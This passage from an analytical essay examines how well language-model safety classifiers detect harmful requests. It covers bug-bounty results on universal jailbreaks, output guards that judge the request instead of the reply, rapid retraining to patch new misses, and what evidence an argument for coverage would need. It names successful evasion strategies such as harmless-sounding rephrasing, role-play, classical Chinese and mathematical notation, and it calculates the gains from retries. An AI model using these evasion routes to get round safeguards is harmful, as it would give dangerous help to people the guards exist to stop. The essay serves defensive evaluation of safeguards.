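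However, those attempts are disguised versions of only ten questions, so they test unfamiliar wording much better than unfamiliar subjects. The team also chose the thresholds using the larger set of attempts that included the held-out ones, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours testing an earlier version of the guards, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in the field. None found one, but this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Rephrasing requests to sound harmless was one of the two most successful strategies. Sharma and colleagues think it mainly exploited the grading, because many highly graded answers were less helpful than their scores suggested.

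The successor system by Cunningham and colleagues judges the reply together with the request. Participants tried to break several versions, and the team counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
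| One guard for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is weak evidence that it is harder to break. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time, assuming attempts are independent. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Under the same assumptions, they would do this well less than 5% of the time. That is better evidence that judging the reply in context helps, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

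The final system added about 1% to computation, according to Anthropic. Its flag rate of 0.05% is possible partly because it covers a narrow field. Few people ask about weapons of mass destruction, so a specialised guard can flag very little traffic and still catch most of what it looks for. These results don't carry over to a general guard that covers fraud, harassment, self-harm and other harms. If 0.1% of all traffic were harmful, a general guard that flagged 0.05% would miss at least half of the harmful traffic.

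Reading the reply also helps only if the guard bases its verdict on it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham, 2026) trained an output guard on 478,532 replies organised by written rules, then tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same request. The guard judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, whereas random guessing would get 25% right. It had learned to judge the request rather than the reply. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first word, so it could usually reach the right verdict without reading further.

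The team added 106,043 replies designed to correct this, including many that turn harmful partway through, and averaged the retrained guard with the original. The resulting guard's average F1 score on six benchmarks was 83.6, up from 72.8, and it produced 38% fewer false positives. The original guard had learned the wrong rule even though its training data covered 46 policies in nearly half a million examples.

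Larger guards generalise better in some respects. Sharma and colleagues found that recall at a fixed false-positive rate generally rose with model size, the amount of training data and the number of rewriting methods. Size helps less when the relevant policy is missing. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3Guard's F1 score on misinformation about territorial sovereignty was 27.1 with 0.6 billion parameters, 14.3 with four billion and 21.2 with eight billion.

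### Patching new misses quickly

Coverage doesn't have to be complete at launch if developers can repair gaps before attackers do much damage. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, used a language model to generate about 1,000 similar attempts per strategy, and retrained a guard on them. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on new variants.

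Ming and colleagues describe a similar process in a commercial guard from the security company Sangfor. Once staff confirm a new kind of miss, the system generates matched harmful and harmless examples, selects those that the guard finds difficult and retrains it. This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system repaired 14 of 15 gaps without further help. These are the F1 scores for six of them:

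| New threat, in the order of repair | Original guard | Just before its own patch | After its own patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation on territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
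| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Each patch works very well on its target, but earlier patches for other threats had added only 3 to 11 points on that target. The guard did not become good at recognising new threats, so its operators had to find each one.

Finding misses may take much longer than fixing them. Suppose people send 20 requests a day of some new harmful kind, the guard misses 18, and someone reports one miss in 20. Collecting 30 examples for retraining then takes about 33 days, during which the guard misses 600 requests. The day spent retraining adds only 18 more. *LiSA* (2026) makes a similar point about guards for AI agents, where failures are sparse and feedback comes as occasional user reports. Natural misses are probably even harder to discover, because a person who receives the harmful answer they wanted has no reason to complain.

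Automatic discovery doesn't yet solve this. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, another system's unfamiliarity detector never flagged either kind of misinformation, because the texts looked ordinary. Sangfor's own system groups unusual conversations by meaning and sends a group to staff once it reaches 30 conversations, so a rare harm could go unreviewed for a long time.

Peng and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where developers detect failures in time and each failure does little damage. If a single answer could cause a catastrophe, developers can't rely on patching failures after they occur.

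### What an argument without coverage would need

Some safeguards don't depend on the guard's training data including similar requests. A developer could remove dangerous knowledge from the protected model, reserve sensitive functions for verified users, or design the service so that a user gains little from one missed request. Researchers may also develop detectors that recognise harm in unfamiliar forms. Showing that any of these works would require a different kind of evidence from a high benchmark score.

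A detector's miss rate should stay roughly level as requests move further from its training data. A fair test requires fixing the threshold first, then letting people outside the project choose whole subjects and styles that the developer has not seen. Karne's method adds two useful checks: the verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes, and recall should be high on requests that the protected model would answer. Evaluators should also report false alarm rates separately for different groups of users, because an average of 1% can hide a group whose harmless queries the detector nearly always flags.

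The developer would also need to review unflagged traffic. In the example with 1,000 indirect requests a day, 460 misses are among about 989,000 unflagged queries, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain around five. If careful reviewers found none, the rule of three would limit the miss rate to 0.03% of unflagged traffic, or about 300 queries a day. This guarantee is weak, but it applies to real use because the sample is random. It also requires reviewers who can recognise indirect requests.

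An argument that misses do little harm needs numbers too. Sharma and colleagues sketch one for complex scientific processes, where a person needs correct help with many steps. If a process has ten steps and each request for help has a 46% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all ten answers is

$$0.46^{10}\approx0.04\%$$

But with three independent tries at each step, the chance of success per step rises to 84%, and the chance of completing all ten steps to 18%. Someone who finds one style of wording that works every time could get all ten answers. The argument holds only if the service also limits retries, for example by tracking related requests across conversations and restricting the account after the first few flags.
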